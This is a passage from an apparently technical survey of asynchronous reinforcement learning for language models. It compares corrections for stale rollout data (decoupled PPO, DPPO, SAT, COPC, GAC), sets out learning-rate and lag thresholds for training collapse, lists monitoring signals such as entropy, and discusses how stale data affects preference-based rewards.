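$$J=\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\mu}\,\min\big(r_tA_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_t\big)\right],\qquad r_t=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}$$

The proximal policy $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ is a recent version of the policy and is the centre of the trust region. In the example, the sampling weight is 1.5 and $r_t$ is 1.07, so learning continues. The trainer needs the token's probability under a third policy, and the sampling weight can still become extreme unless the developer caps it.

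In the original experiments, which trained small networks on 16 simple video games, ordinary PPO performed worse when the data was made even slightly stale, while the decoupled version lost little performance until the data was about eight iterations old. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that AReaL brought the method to asynchronous training of language models.

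DPPO, from *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), limits the absolute change in a token's probability, $|\pi-\mu|$, instead of the ratio $\pi/\mu$ that PPO limits. If a rare token goes from 0.0001 to 0.001, the ratio is 10 but the probability changes by only 0.0009. If a common token goes from 0.90 to 0.99, the ratio is only 1.1 but the probability changes by 0.09. PPO blocks the first change and permits the second, while DPPO with a limit of 0.05 does the opposite.

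Yang and colleagues instead make the trust region narrower for tokens that look stale. Their method, SAT, computes $d=\log\rho$ for each token and finds $q$, the 90th percentile of $|d|$ in the batch. For tokens beyond $q$, it shrinks the clipping radius:

$$\tilde\varepsilon=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+(|d|/q)^2}\qquad\text{if } |d|>q$$

SAT moves only the clipping limit on the side of 1 where the token's ratio already lies. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $q=0.05$, a token with $d=0.10$ has a ratio of 1.105 and an upper limit of 1.04. In a good rollout, its gradient is therefore zero, whereas PPO would keep the gradient until the ratio reached 1.2. In a bad rollout, its gradient is unchanged because SAT, like PPO, does not clip high ratios there.

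SAT's treatment of a token depends on how much its probability has changed relative to other tokens in the batch, not on the lag. A token whose probability has changed by 3% can lose its gradient in a batch where most probabilities changed less, and keep it in a batch where many changed more. If $q$ exceeds about 0.22, every token beyond it already lies outside PPO's ordinary limits, so SAT adds no further restriction on updates that would push the token's probability further from its old value. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the trust region does not necessarily narrow as the lag grows.

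### Correcting the advantage as well

Even a perfect token weight multiplies an advantage that depends on how the old policy finished the rollout. A sound early step gets a poor score if the old policy later made a mistake, even if the current policy would no longer make that mistake. *COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this *advantage staleness*.

Their method starts from PPO's advantage, a sum of $\delta$ values that requires a value model, and weights the later ones by how likely the current policy is to repeat those tokens:

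$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\sum_{j>t}(\gamma\lambda)^{j-t}\,\bar\rho_j\,\delta_j,\qquad \bar\rho_j=\text{clip}(\rho_j,\,1-\eta_A\epsilon_\ell,\,1+\eta_A\epsilon_h)$$

The constants $\epsilon_\ell$ and $\epsilon_h$ set a basic clipping range, and $\eta_A$ widens or narrows it. For example, if $\gamma\lambda=1$, a token has $\delta_t=0.1$, a later mistake has $\delta=-0.8$, and every other $\delta$ is zero, the ordinary advantage is −0.70. If the current policy is half as likely to make the mistake as the policy that generated the data, the ratio is 0.5. Without clipping, the corrected advantage is $0.1-0.5\times0.8=-0.30$. A clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 raises the ratio to 0.8, so the corrected advantage becomes $0.1-0.8\times0.8=-0.54$.

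Each term contains only one token's ratio, so the correction avoids the long product that ruins the exact weight, but it relies on the value model to judge each step well. V-trace, an older method that also corrects the advantage, multiplies truncated ratios along the rollout. If the ratios are truncated at 1 and log-probabilities differ by 0.0085 on average, as they did for Beam, the product falls to about 1% after 1,000 tokens, so a final reward would hardly affect the early tokens.

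COPC also masks tokens whose ratio leaves a second range, with its own width $\eta_P$. Hu and colleagues show that the two corrections interact. If $\Delta$ is the error in a token's weight $\rho$ and $e$ is the error in its advantage $A$, the error in their product is

$$\Delta A+\rho\,e+\Delta e$$

The last term means the best setting for one correction depends on the setting of the other. In sweeps at lags of 8, 12 and 16, widening $\eta_A$ from 0.25 to 0.75 raised accuracy when the mask was strict and lowered it when the mask was loose.

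The main comparisons used a 4-billion-parameter model that solved mathematics problems with tools and a 3-billion-parameter model that answered questions by searching. The scores are averages over five benchmarks for mathematics and seven for question answering.

| Method | Mathematics with tools | Search |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 43.6 | 37.4 |
| V-trace | 45.4 | 37.8 |
| DAPO (GRPO variant with a wider upper limit) | 46.4 | 41.3 |
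| SAO (two-sided token mask) | 47.9 | 39.8 |
| AReaL (decoupled PPO) | 48.3 | 41.8 |
| COPC with ordinary advantages | 48.1 | 40.8 |
| COPC | 50.3 | 44.6 |

The last two rows differ only in the corrected advantage, which adds 2.2 points in mathematics and 3.8 in search. It also improved stability in the search runs, where most of the asynchronous baselines collapsed late in training and COPC with ordinary advantages degraded sharply, while the full method remained stable. With the full method, a step took 239 seconds in mathematics, compared with 237 for asynchronous PPO and 411 for synchronous PPO. A developer switching from GRPO would also have to train a value model.

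Hu and colleagues chose the correction strengths from sweeps on AIME 2025, which is also one of the five mathematics tests. This may favour COPC a little, but its gain over AReaL was 2.3 points on both AIME 2025 and AIME 2024, and it also gained on the other three tests.

COPC reached similar AIME 2025 scores at lags from 8 to 64 updates. No other method was tested at a lag of 64, so this shows that COPC tolerates data this stale on this model, but not that other methods fail on it. The baselines also omit GSPO, CISPO and M2PO, the obvious alternatives for a developer without a value model.

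### Comparisons under common conditions

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared losses with far more compute than most studies. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a lag of up to eight updates and fitted a curve to its pass rate $R$ on held-out problems:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

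$C$ is the compute used so far, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain. $A$ now stands for the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, not an advantage, and $B$ describes how steeply the pass rate rises toward that ceiling.

In the early experiments, CISPO and GSPO reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO. The team then combined CISPO with its other best choices into one recipe and changed one part at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours for each run. Replacing CISPO with DAPO in this recipe left the ceiling about the same but lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77. If the midpoints were equal, the DAPO run would reach 92% of its possible gain at four times the midpoint compute, compared with 94% for the CISPO run.

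The difference is most likely smaller because the full recipe had already removed other sources of instability. For instance, it computed the final layer in FP32, which Khatri and colleagues report helps losses like DAPO's a great deal by reducing numerical mismatch. Better numerics can therefore provide some of the same benefit as a better loss.

CISPO's remaining advantage was that it needed little tuning. Caps of 4, 5 and 8 gave similar results, whereas changing DAPO's upper clipping limit changed the performance ceiling. GSPO was also insensitive to the exact value of its limit once it was roughly the right size, but the original setting of around $10^{-4}$ did poorly and the team needed about $4\times10^{-3}$. Several GSPO runs diverged partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model.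 The team looked for a bug and found none. With CISPO, the team's recipe trained the smaller model for 100,000 GPU-hours and Scout for 50,000 without such failures.

The Qwen team's study suggests the opposite about clipping. It used a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and deliberately enlarged the mismatch by generating text in FP8, an 8-bit format. With one update per batch, a plain policy gradient with the token ratio was the most stable method, and removing the ratio led to rapid collapse. With two or four updates per batch, runs needed both clipping and routing replay to avoid collapse. Replaying the trainer's own earlier routing worked best at two updates, but at four and eight those runs eventually failed, and replaying the generation software's routing did better.

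The Qwen team infers from this that CISPO can be unstable. It did not test CISPO by name, but its runs without clipping capped the token weight at 5, which makes their loss almost the same as CISPO with that cap. Training with nearly the same loss therefore collapsed in the Qwen study but ran for 100,000 GPU-hours in the other. The studies differ in numerical precision, in how they average over tokens, and in whether they reuse a batch for several updates, and neither isolates the cause. The safest reading is that a developer can drop clipping when the numerics are good but should keep it when generation uses low precision.

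Yang and colleagues tested the widest range of corrections on one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. The scores below are from each run's best checkpoint on AIME 2024, with eight answers per question.

| Method | Lag 1 | Lag 8 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.3 | 30.2, then collapsed |
| GSPO | 32.3 | 31.5, then collapsed |
| GRPO with truncated importance sampling | 31.6 | 31.5 |
| GSPO with truncated importance sampling | 32.9 | 31.2 |
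| GSPO with routing replay | 34.0 | 33.1 |
| GSPO with both | 31.9 | 32.9 |
| DPPO | 34.0 | 32.7 |
| SAT with GSPO | 34.2 | 32.7 |
| SAT with GSPO and routing replay | 35.8 | 34.8 |

The collapses at a lag of 8 are the clearest finding, since every method with an added safeguard avoided them in these runs. The ranking among the methods that didn't collapse is much less certain. SAT's lead of about 2 points over DPPO at that lag amounts to five more correct answers out of 240. Each result also comes from a single run, and the best checkpoint was chosen using the same benchmark. Without routing replay, SAT with GSPO only ties DPPO.

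It is also unclear what SAT did in the GSPO runs. The paper's main text gives one clipping radius, 0.2, and GSPO's averaged ratio almost never moves that far from 1. If the GSPO runs used this radius, the ordinary limit and SAT's narrower one could each have affected only a few extreme rollouts at most, and much of the difference between GSPO and SAT would be due to chance. The grid leaves out CISPO, M2PO and decoupled PPO.

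No study compares all the leading corrections on one model. In the existing studies, stability matters more than the choice of loss. The Qwen team found that its stabilised runs reached similar peaks regardless of the number of updates per batch, and Khatri and colleagues found similar ceilings once the rest of the recipe was sound.

### Does training need the ratio at all?

A correction can help by making the average more accurate or by making the updates smaller. GSPO's weights are almost exactly 1, which suggests that the second effect is important. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) develops this argument. Its method limits the update with a gate that doesn't use the old policy's probabilities, and it cites parallel work that also attributes stability to restraining the update. It also reports that GPG, which uses neither ratios nor clipping,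 was stable only with a strong KL penalty.

The Qwen team's run that collapsed without the ratio had no clipping or other restraint in its place, so it doesn't contradict this. *GAC* (2026) goes further. It leaves the loss unchanged and suppresses the part of each update that aligns with stale gradients. Even this may be unnecessary at small lags, where the adaptive scheduling system mentioned above trained with unmodified GRPO. Its developers make no claim about larger lags.

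### Which corrections developers can use today

Pan's October 2026 survey of seven open-source training frameworks found GSPO and DAPO's wider upper clipping limit in all seven. CISPO, truncated importance sampling, and masked importance sampling are each in six. Truncated importance sampling is the only one of these methods that any framework turns on automatically. TRL does so whenever vLLM generates the text. AReaL, one of the seven, offers decoupled PPO.

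Adoption by frameworks is weak evidence of a method's quality. Five frameworks added GSPO within a week of its publication, before outside teams could have tested it at scale, and Khatri and colleagues reported their divergences only later. Pan's list of recent methods included in at least three frameworks does not contain M2PO, TOPR or trust-region masking. SAT and COPC are too recent for the survey, which covers papers up to June 2026, so a developer who wants either will probably have to implement it and run the missing comparison with CISPO.

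## Choosing the lag and the learning rate, and recognising a collapse

Corrections to the loss make stale data safer to use, but a developer still has to decide how stale the data may become. That choice depends on the learning rate, which scales each change to the weights. After eight small updates, the policy can be closer to the version that generated the data than it would be after one large update.

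Song and colleagues varied the lag and the learning rate together in plain GRPO, with the usual clipping, a weak KL penalty and no other safeguards. They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, using eight rollouts for each of 256 problems at every update. The trainer sent new weights to the generation software once every $S$ updates, so the lag rose from 0 to $S-1$ and then returned to 0. The learning rate $\eta$ stayed constant during each run.

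### Two regularities in the collapses

The table shows the update at which each run collapsed. Both models gave the same results in all twelve settings.

| Updates between synchronisations | $\eta=10^{-6}$ | $\eta=5\times10^{-7}$ | $\eta=2\times10^{-7}$ | $\eta=10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on $S\eta$, the product of the interval and the learning rate. Every run with a product of $1.6\times10^{-6}$ or less was stable, and every run with $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or more collapsed. In longer runs of the 3-billion-parameter model at interval 32, the run with a learning rate of $8\times10^{-8}$, a product of $2.56\times10^{-6}$, was still stable after about 1,400 updates. Doubling the interval therefore means roughly halving the learning rate to keep the product the same.

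When a run collapsed depended on the learning rate alone. In every unstable Llama run, the number of updates times the learning rate had reached the same total:

$$t_{\text{collapse}}\times\eta = 3.2\times10^{-5}$$

This total acts as a collapse budget. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, had a budget of $6.4\times10^{-5}$ at interval 16. It collapsed at updates 64, 128 and 320 for the three higher learning rates, and was stable for about 800 updates at $10^{-7}$. Song and colleagues also used different training problems for this model, so the larger budget may not come from the model itself. They tried only one interval, so the Qwen runs don't show whether lag affects when collapse happens.

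The collapse times are approximate, because Song and colleagues date a collapse by the first synchronised version of the policy whose reward has dropped. At interval 32 and the highest learning rate, a collapse dated to update 32 could have happened at any point in the first 32 updates. At $5\times10^{-7}$, the collapse came between updates 57 and 64 with interval 8, and between 33 and 64 with interval 32, so the longer interval could have made it happen much earlier. The closest comparison is at $2\times10^{-7}$, where the ranges are 145 to 160 for interval 16 and 129 to 160 for interval 32, so the true times could still differ by almost a fifth.

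### Calibrating a run

These thresholds belong to one training setup, but a developer can measure the equivalent numbers for another. The rule that Song and colleagues propose comes down to five steps:

1. Fix the model, data, batch size, optimiser and loss, because changing any of them could change the thresholds.
2. Run a coarse grid of intervals and constant learning rates, including some settings that are likely to fail.
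3. Record the largest stable product $S\eta$ and the smallest one that collapsed. Multiply each collapse time by its learning rate to estimate the budget.
4. Choose an interval that suits the hardware, and a learning rate that keeps the product at or below the largest stable value.
5. Run that setting well past the budget divided by the learning rate, and then for the full planned length.

For example, suppose a developer trains the 3-billion-parameter Llama model at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-7}$ and an interval of 8. The product of the two is $1.6\times10^{-6}$, and the run is stable. If the developer then raises the interval to 32 to keep the GPUs busier, the product rises to $6.4\times10^{-6}$ and the run collapses at update 160.

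Halving the learning rate to $10^{-7}$ delays the collapse but does not prevent it. The product is still $3.2\times10^{-6}$, and the run passes update 160 without trouble but collapses at update 320, so a test that stopped at update 300 would have missed the collapse. If lowering the learning rate to $8\times10^{-8}$ had also only delayed the collapse, it would have come at about update 400. Instead, the run was stable for more than three times that long, and none of three runs with different random seeds collapsed within 500 updates.

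This stability requires a final learning rate 2.5 times smaller than the original. If progress is roughly proportional to the sum of the learning rates across updates, the longer interval is worthwhile only if it makes updates more than 2.5 times as fast. That is unlikely at these intervals, since *GAC* reports that most asynchronous systems get no faster beyond a lag of 16.

A falling learning rate makes the test harder to interpret. Summed over a run of a given length, a cosine schedule that ends at zero gives half the total of a constant rate held at its peak. Such a run can look stable only because it ended before using up its collapse budget. The falling rate may also bring the product below the threshold partway through the run. Song and colleagues used constant rates and tested neither case.

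### Why a lower rate may only delay the failure

Between synchronisations, the policy moves while the behaviour policy stays fixed. Song and colleagues show that, under some smoothness assumptions, the error this causes in the average gradient has an upper limit:

$$\|\text{error}\|\le C\,k\,\eta$$

Here $k$ is the current lag and $C$ is a constant for the setup. The limit grows with each update and returns to zero at synchronisation.

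An error of this size does little harm if it points in a random direction. It is dangerous if it points the way the policy has just been moving, because it then pushes the policy further from its data and makes the next error larger. GRPO's normalisation can cause this. Suppose the old policy solved a problem 10% of the time and the current one solves it 25% of the time. The old rollouts have a smaller spread of rewards than the current policy's would, and dividing by it makes the push too strong, by about 15% in groups of eight according to Song and colleagues' formula. On easy problems the push is too weak instead, by about 13% if the success rate has risen from 75% to 90%.

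If $S\eta$ is small, gradient noise overwhelms this feedback. Above a threshold value of $S\eta$, the drift can sustain itself from one synchronisation to the next. The optimiser, AdamW, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so each step then moves the policy a distance roughly proportional to the learning rate. The loss stops being a reliable guide once the policy has moved a fixed distance, which happens when the learning rate summed over steps reaches a fixed total.

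Lowering the learning rate therefore stops the drift if it brings the product below the threshold. Otherwise, the policy drifts just as far but over more updates, and the reward may keep improving until shortly before the collapse.

The explanation fits the results, but Song and colleagues did not measure its central steps. Clipping, for instance, counteracts the feedback, so the overall direction of the error is an assumption. The missing tests they list include comparing gradients from stale and fresh data at the same weights and measuring how far the weights have moved.

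### Evidence that lag affects the timing

*GAC*, by contrast, found that runs with larger lags collapsed sooner. It trained Qwen3-1.7B, also on competition mathematics, with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ in all runs. The synchronous run was stable, while runs with lags of 8, 16 and 32 collapsed around steps 220, 150 and 130. Summed over the steps before collapse, their learning rates came to $2.2\times10^{-4}$, $1.5\times10^{-4}$ and $1.3\times10^{-4}$, so these runs lasted longer than Song and colleagues' budgets would predict.

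The two studies define lag differently. In *GAC* it is fixed, so at lag 16 the data always comes from the policy 16 updates earlier. In Song and colleagues' runs, the lag varies within each interval of $S$ updates and averages $(S-1)/2$, so an interval of 33 has the same average lag as a fixed lag of 16. Converting between the two definitions doesn't explain why timing varied with lag in only one of the studies.

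Differences in how the papers date a collapse don't explain it either. Song and colleagues date each collapse by the policy version that produced the poor rollouts. If *GAC* instead used the step at which the trainer logged the poor rollouts, subtracting the lag puts its collapses at 212, 134 and 98, which makes the dependence on lag stronger.

Song and colleagues' theory allows one explanation. The timing of the collapse is independent of lag only once the drift has reached full speed. Below that speed, a longer lag makes the policy drift faster and collapse sooner, with less effect as the drift nears full speed. The times in *GAC* fit this pattern, since raising the lag from 8 to 16 brought the collapse forward by about 70 steps, and raising it from 16 to 32 by only 20 more. But those runs were far above the Llama threshold, where the drift should already be close to full speed, so the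 explanation works only if the threshold was much higher in that setup. It may have been, since *GAC* lists a sampling temperature of 0.6 and a nucleus threshold of 0.95, while Song and colleagues sampled from the full distribution at temperature 1.

Running both lag schedules on one model, with the same sampling settings and the same definition of collapse, would show which differences matter. The experiment also needs several learning rates, because *GAC* used only one and so could not test either of Song and colleagues' regularities. Until that experiment is run, a developer should estimate the budget at the interval the run will use.

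### Suppressing repeated gradient directions

The remedy in *GAC* acts on the gradient just before the optimiser uses it. It compares each gradient $g_t$ with the previous one through their cosine similarity:

$$c_t=\frac{g_t\cdot g_{t-1}}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_{t-1}\|}$$

A similarity near 0 means the two gradients point in unrelated directions, and a similarity near 1 means they point the same way. In synchronous runs, 83 to 99% of updates had a similarity between −0.05 and 0.05, depending on the model. The similarity rose well above this range in the stale runs that collapsed.

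If the size of $c_t$ is at most 0.05, GAC leaves the gradient alone. If it is 0.3 or more, the trainer skips the update. In between, GAC shrinks only the part of the gradient that lies along the previous one:

$$g'_t=g_\perp+\frac{0.05}{|c_t|}\,g_\parallel$$

Here $g_\parallel$ is the part along the previous gradient and $g_\perp$ is the rest. At a similarity of 0.2, GAC keeps a quarter of $g_\parallel$ and all of $g_\perp$. The method needs no extra pass through the model, but it must store a copy of the previous gradient.

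The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. The fourth column shows the higher score of two other methods, M2PO and BAPO (which adapts its clipping limits).

| Model | Synchronous GRPO | GRPO, lag 16 | M2PO or BAPO, lag 16 | GAC, lag 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 | 21.4 | 22.8 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.9 | 32.9 | 34.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.4 | 47.0 | 49.7 | 54.0 |
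| Qwen3-8B | 53.8 | 48.0 | 49.8 | 53.7 |

GAC came within half a point of synchronous training on every model, using the same two thresholds throughout. The comparison doesn't include a lower learning rate, which is the simplest alternative according to Song and colleagues' results.

*GAC* also presents the similarity as an early warning of collapse. At lag 8 it jumped around step 180, about 40 steps before the collapse, and at lag 16 it began to rise around step 80, about 70 steps before. Song and colleagues measured the same quantity and found that it gave much less warning near the stability boundary. At interval 32 and a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, the similarity fell to about 0.05, as in a stable run, and rose again only shortly before the collapse. This happened with all three random seeds, and also with Qwen3-8B at $2\times10^{-7}$.

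The two studies, which both involved Haofeng Xu, have compatible findings. *GAC* used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and Song and colleagues also saw high similarity for much of the run at rates of $5\times10^{-7}$ and above. The warning appears to come early when a run is far beyond the boundary and late when it is only just beyond, which is when a developer is most likely to mistake the run for a stable one.

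Song and colleagues suggest that the warning comes late because the weights with the noisiest gradients dominate the similarity, whereas AdamW rescales every weight separately. A steady drift in weights with small gradients could therefore move the policy without showing up in $c_t$. If they are right, GAC might also intervene too late near the boundary. Neither study tested it there.

These experiments all used mathematics problems with program-checked answers and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Song and colleagues ran most settings once and repeated only the 3-billion-parameter runs at interval 32. Their thresholds apply to GRPO without corrections for stale data. Beam's average lag of five versions corresponds to an interval of 11, but there is no evidence that a Llama threshold applies to a 501-billion-parameter model with a different training system.

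### What to watch during a run

Verma reports that most failing runs showed signs of trouble 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly dropped. This estimate comes from one developer's experiments on a few GPUs. Each of the usual signals can also miss some kinds of failure.

*Reward and held-out accuracy.* If reward rises while held-out accuracy falls, the policy may be hacking the reward, or the trainer may be computing the loss on the wrong tokens. Neither measure gives much warning of a collapse from stale data, because both can improve until the collapse begins. The reward also measures the older policy that generated the rollouts, not the current one. Evaluations may also be too infrequent. Song and colleagues evaluated every 25 updates, so their fastest runs had time for only one evaluation during training before they collapsed. Small test sets also make accuracy noisy. Near 50% accuracy,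 the 95% margin of error is about 16 points with 36 questions and 4.4 points with 500.

Divergence between generation and training can reveal numerical faults that don't show in the generated text. When Verma generated rollouts with weights compressed to 4 bits, 18.6% of the tokens had importance ratios outside the range 0.8 to 1.2. But this divergence measures only how far the policy has moved since it generated the data. If Song and colleagues are right that a run fails once the policy has moved a fixed total distance, the divergence could look the same in every cycle until the run fails. The KL divergence from the original model tracks total movement better, but it also rises when the model is learning normally. Verma suggests investigating when it passes about 0.5.

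A sudden rise in the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, often comes before a failure. In one run that used GRPO's clipping limit of 0.2 with GSPO, which needs a far smaller limit, the norm reached about a million on the first step. Many trainers scale down any gradient with a norm above 1, so the log has to record the norm before scaling. AdamW largely removes the gradient's scale from its updates, so the policy can drift even when the norm looks normal. A very low norm may mean that all the answers within each group got the same reward and the policy has stopped learning.

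*Response length.* Longer responses may reflect better reasoning or just padding, and length alone doesn't show which. Verma looks for a median length that keeps rising after accuracy has levelled off, which typically happened between steps 100 and 200. For agents, the number of turns per task may give an earlier sign, and Verma sets the alarm at 1.5 times the normal number. That threshold comes from the same search-agent runs in which the pattern appeared, so it needs recalibrating for other tasks.

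### Entropy collapse and entropy explosion

Verma considers entropy the most useful single warning. It measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H=-\sum_v \pi(v)\log\pi(v)$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the trainer averages $H$ over the positions in the batch. The entropy is 0.69 when two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and 0.06 when their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01.

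Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy because it makes the tokens in successful rollouts more likely. As the distribution narrows, the rollouts for a prompt become more alike and more often all receive the same reward, so more prompts provide no learning signal. In Verma's first run with a search agent, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The software kept running normally, but further training only repeated the same behaviour.

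Adding a bonus for high entropy to the training objective to prevent collapse can cause the opposite failure. When the bonus was large, the policy gained more from spreading its probability widely than from answering well, and its text became incoherent. Verma found no smaller bonus that stayed balanced, because the pressure towards low entropy changes during a run while the bonus stays fixed. A wider upper clipping limit delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

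Verma had more success with Clip-Cov, a method from earlier research. It selects tokens with both unusually high probability and unusually high advantage, since reinforcing these narrows the distribution most, and removes the gradient from a small share of them, which in this run was 0.02% of all tokens. Entropy oscillated less and less, reached about 0.73 and then declined slowly towards 0.64.

Steady entropy does not guarantee progress, however. In a run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed high while accuracy fluctuated with no clear trend. Low entropy isn't always harmful either. Verma describes GSPO runs in which entropy fell while validation scores improved. Normal levels also differ widely between tasks, so a change from the run's own early level, read alongside held-out accuracy, is more informative than a fixed alarm threshold.

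### An annotated collapse

Verma's fastest collapse happened in a run that trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real software projects. The run used plain GRPO on about 280 tasks, with no KL penalty, entropy bonus or Clip-Cov. A rollout received a reward of 1 if the project's tests passed and 0 otherwise.

| What the log showed | How to read it |
|---|---|
| Almost every attempt failed | Most groups gave no gradient, so a few successes drove the updates |
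| Reward climbed at first | On its own, this was a reason to continue |
| Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps | The policy had almost stopped trying alternatives |
| Responses shrank to about four tokens | The model could no longer write a repair |
| Rewards within each group became identical | No gradient remained to reverse the damage |
| The job kept running without an error | Only the training measurements revealed the failure |

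Verma's standard alarm goes off when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. If entropy fell by a constant percentage each step, it dropped below 0.10 around step 16, and the alarm would have gone off around step 26, when the collapse was almost complete. An alarm based on how fast entropy was falling would have left more time to act.

Verma blames the collapse on the combination of rare rewards and ordinary clipping. The account doesn't show that stale data played any part. The next version, which added Clip-Cov and a KL penalty, survived, but because both changes came together, the result doesn't show which one was needed. A later version with a constant learning rate collapsed again. Verma places this collapse at steps 18 to 22 in one chapter, but in another uses it as an example of a collapse after about 80 stable steps.

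The final version had a lower, gradually falling learning rate, stronger Clip-Cov, a KL coefficient of 0.01 and a limit of ten turns. It ran to step 146 without collapsing, and entropy was still 0.296, almost three times the alarm level. But the model had not learned to fix more bugs. The average reward had slipped from 0.196 to 0.181, and only about 5% of rollouts passed any test.

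## How preference scores behave when the data is stale

All the collapse experiments above used checkers, as did most tests of corrections for stale data. In preference training, the reward can also become less accurate as the policy changes. Few experiments vary both the reward type and the lag, and in the closest one the runs also differ in other ways. Most conclusions about preference rewards on stale data are therefore inferences from separate results.

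### Early evidence from asynchronous RLHF

In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained small Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. A fixed reward model scored the summaries, and the team used a larger "gold" model to measure how often they beat human ones. To vary how stale the data was, the team generated $N$ batches at a time and took one update on each, so the last batch was $N-1$ updates old when it was used.

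With PPO, the win rate was highest at $N=1$, nearly as high at $N=2$, and fell steadily as $N$ rose to 64. When win rate is plotted against drift from the starting model, however, the runs at every lag lie on roughly the same curve. Stale data slowed the policy's progress along the curve but did not worsen the trade-off between win rate and drift.

Online DPO tolerated lag best. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses. In the online version, the policy writes both responses and the scorer picks the better one, $y_+$, over the other, $y_-$. The loss is

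$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right)$$

It was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at $N=64$. Fine-tuning on the better of two responses was less robust, so the advantage probably comes from contrasting the two. Larger policies were also more robust to lag. Using a larger reward model did not improve robustness, although training with one reached the same win rate with less drift.

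At a lag of one update, asynchronous training matched synchronous quality in less time. A chatbot with 8 billion parameters reached the same 57.2% win rate in 38% less time. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with a checker on grade-school mathematics scored 52.6%, compared with 52.2% for synchronous training, in 41% less time. The speedups were similar, at 62% for the chatbot and the 68% the paper reports for the mathematics model, although the paper suggests that asynchrony may suit reasoning even better.

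### Comparing the two rewards at different lags

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closest to varying both factors. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, using a checker for mathematics and a reward model for chat, and varied how often the generation software received new weights. GPT-4o judged the chat results below.

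| Updates between synchronisations | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.7 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| 5 | not reported | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| 100 | 58.9 | too unstable | too unstable |
| Never | 53.7 | 38.3 | 38.2 |

An interval of 100 updates did as well as an interval of 1 with the checker, but the team found it too unstable with the reward model. The lower Arena-Hard score at an interval of 10 is weaker evidence, because the drop was only 1.7 points with an older GPT-4 judge. The two tasks also used different hyperparameters, and the chat runs had only 1,000 prompts, so 100 updates went through them about three times. The results are consistent with preference training tolerating less lag, but they don't show that the reward was the cause.

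The team also trained one model on both rewards. It scored 57.3 on MATH500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard, compared with 58.7 for training on mathematics alone and 50.4 for chat alone. This run was fully online, so it does not show how mixed training responds to lag.

In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics and summarisation with a loss designed to learn from responses of any age. On summarisation, the win rate was 82% when the trainer drew the newest responses for 50% of its prompts, but 67% when it drew them for 40%. They present their method as much better than asynchronous DPO, though at the smallest model size its 86% win rate matched on-policy PPO and was one point above on-policy DPO. A suitable loss can therefore offset much of the effect of lag, but this one still needed plenty of recent data.

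When a checker supplies the reward, some methods tolerate much longer lags. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes a method that scored between 46.3% and 46.6% as the synchronisation interval rose from 8 to 128 updates. At 128 updates, GRPO with truncated importance sampling scored 40.7%. Because the loss can affect results this much, comparisons between papers that use different losses are unreliable.

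### The scorer ages separately from the data

A reward model goes out of date when the policy produces text unlike the text it was trained on. Even if every rollout is at most five updates old, a reward model trained before the run is 1,000 updates behind by update 1,000.

Lag alone doesn't make a fixed scorer less accurate. The scorer gives an old response the same score no matter when it is scored, and that response is probably closer to the scorer's training text than a new one would be. Hu and colleagues found that the advantage can still go stale. The importance ratio also can't correct a wrong score.

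Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated the scorer without collecting new labels. They paused training, then retrained the reward model on its original comparisons with a weight for each pair:

$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{init}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

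The method gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to generate. The team also set the reference model for the KL penalty to the current policy. On summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 62.9% with PPO to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds.

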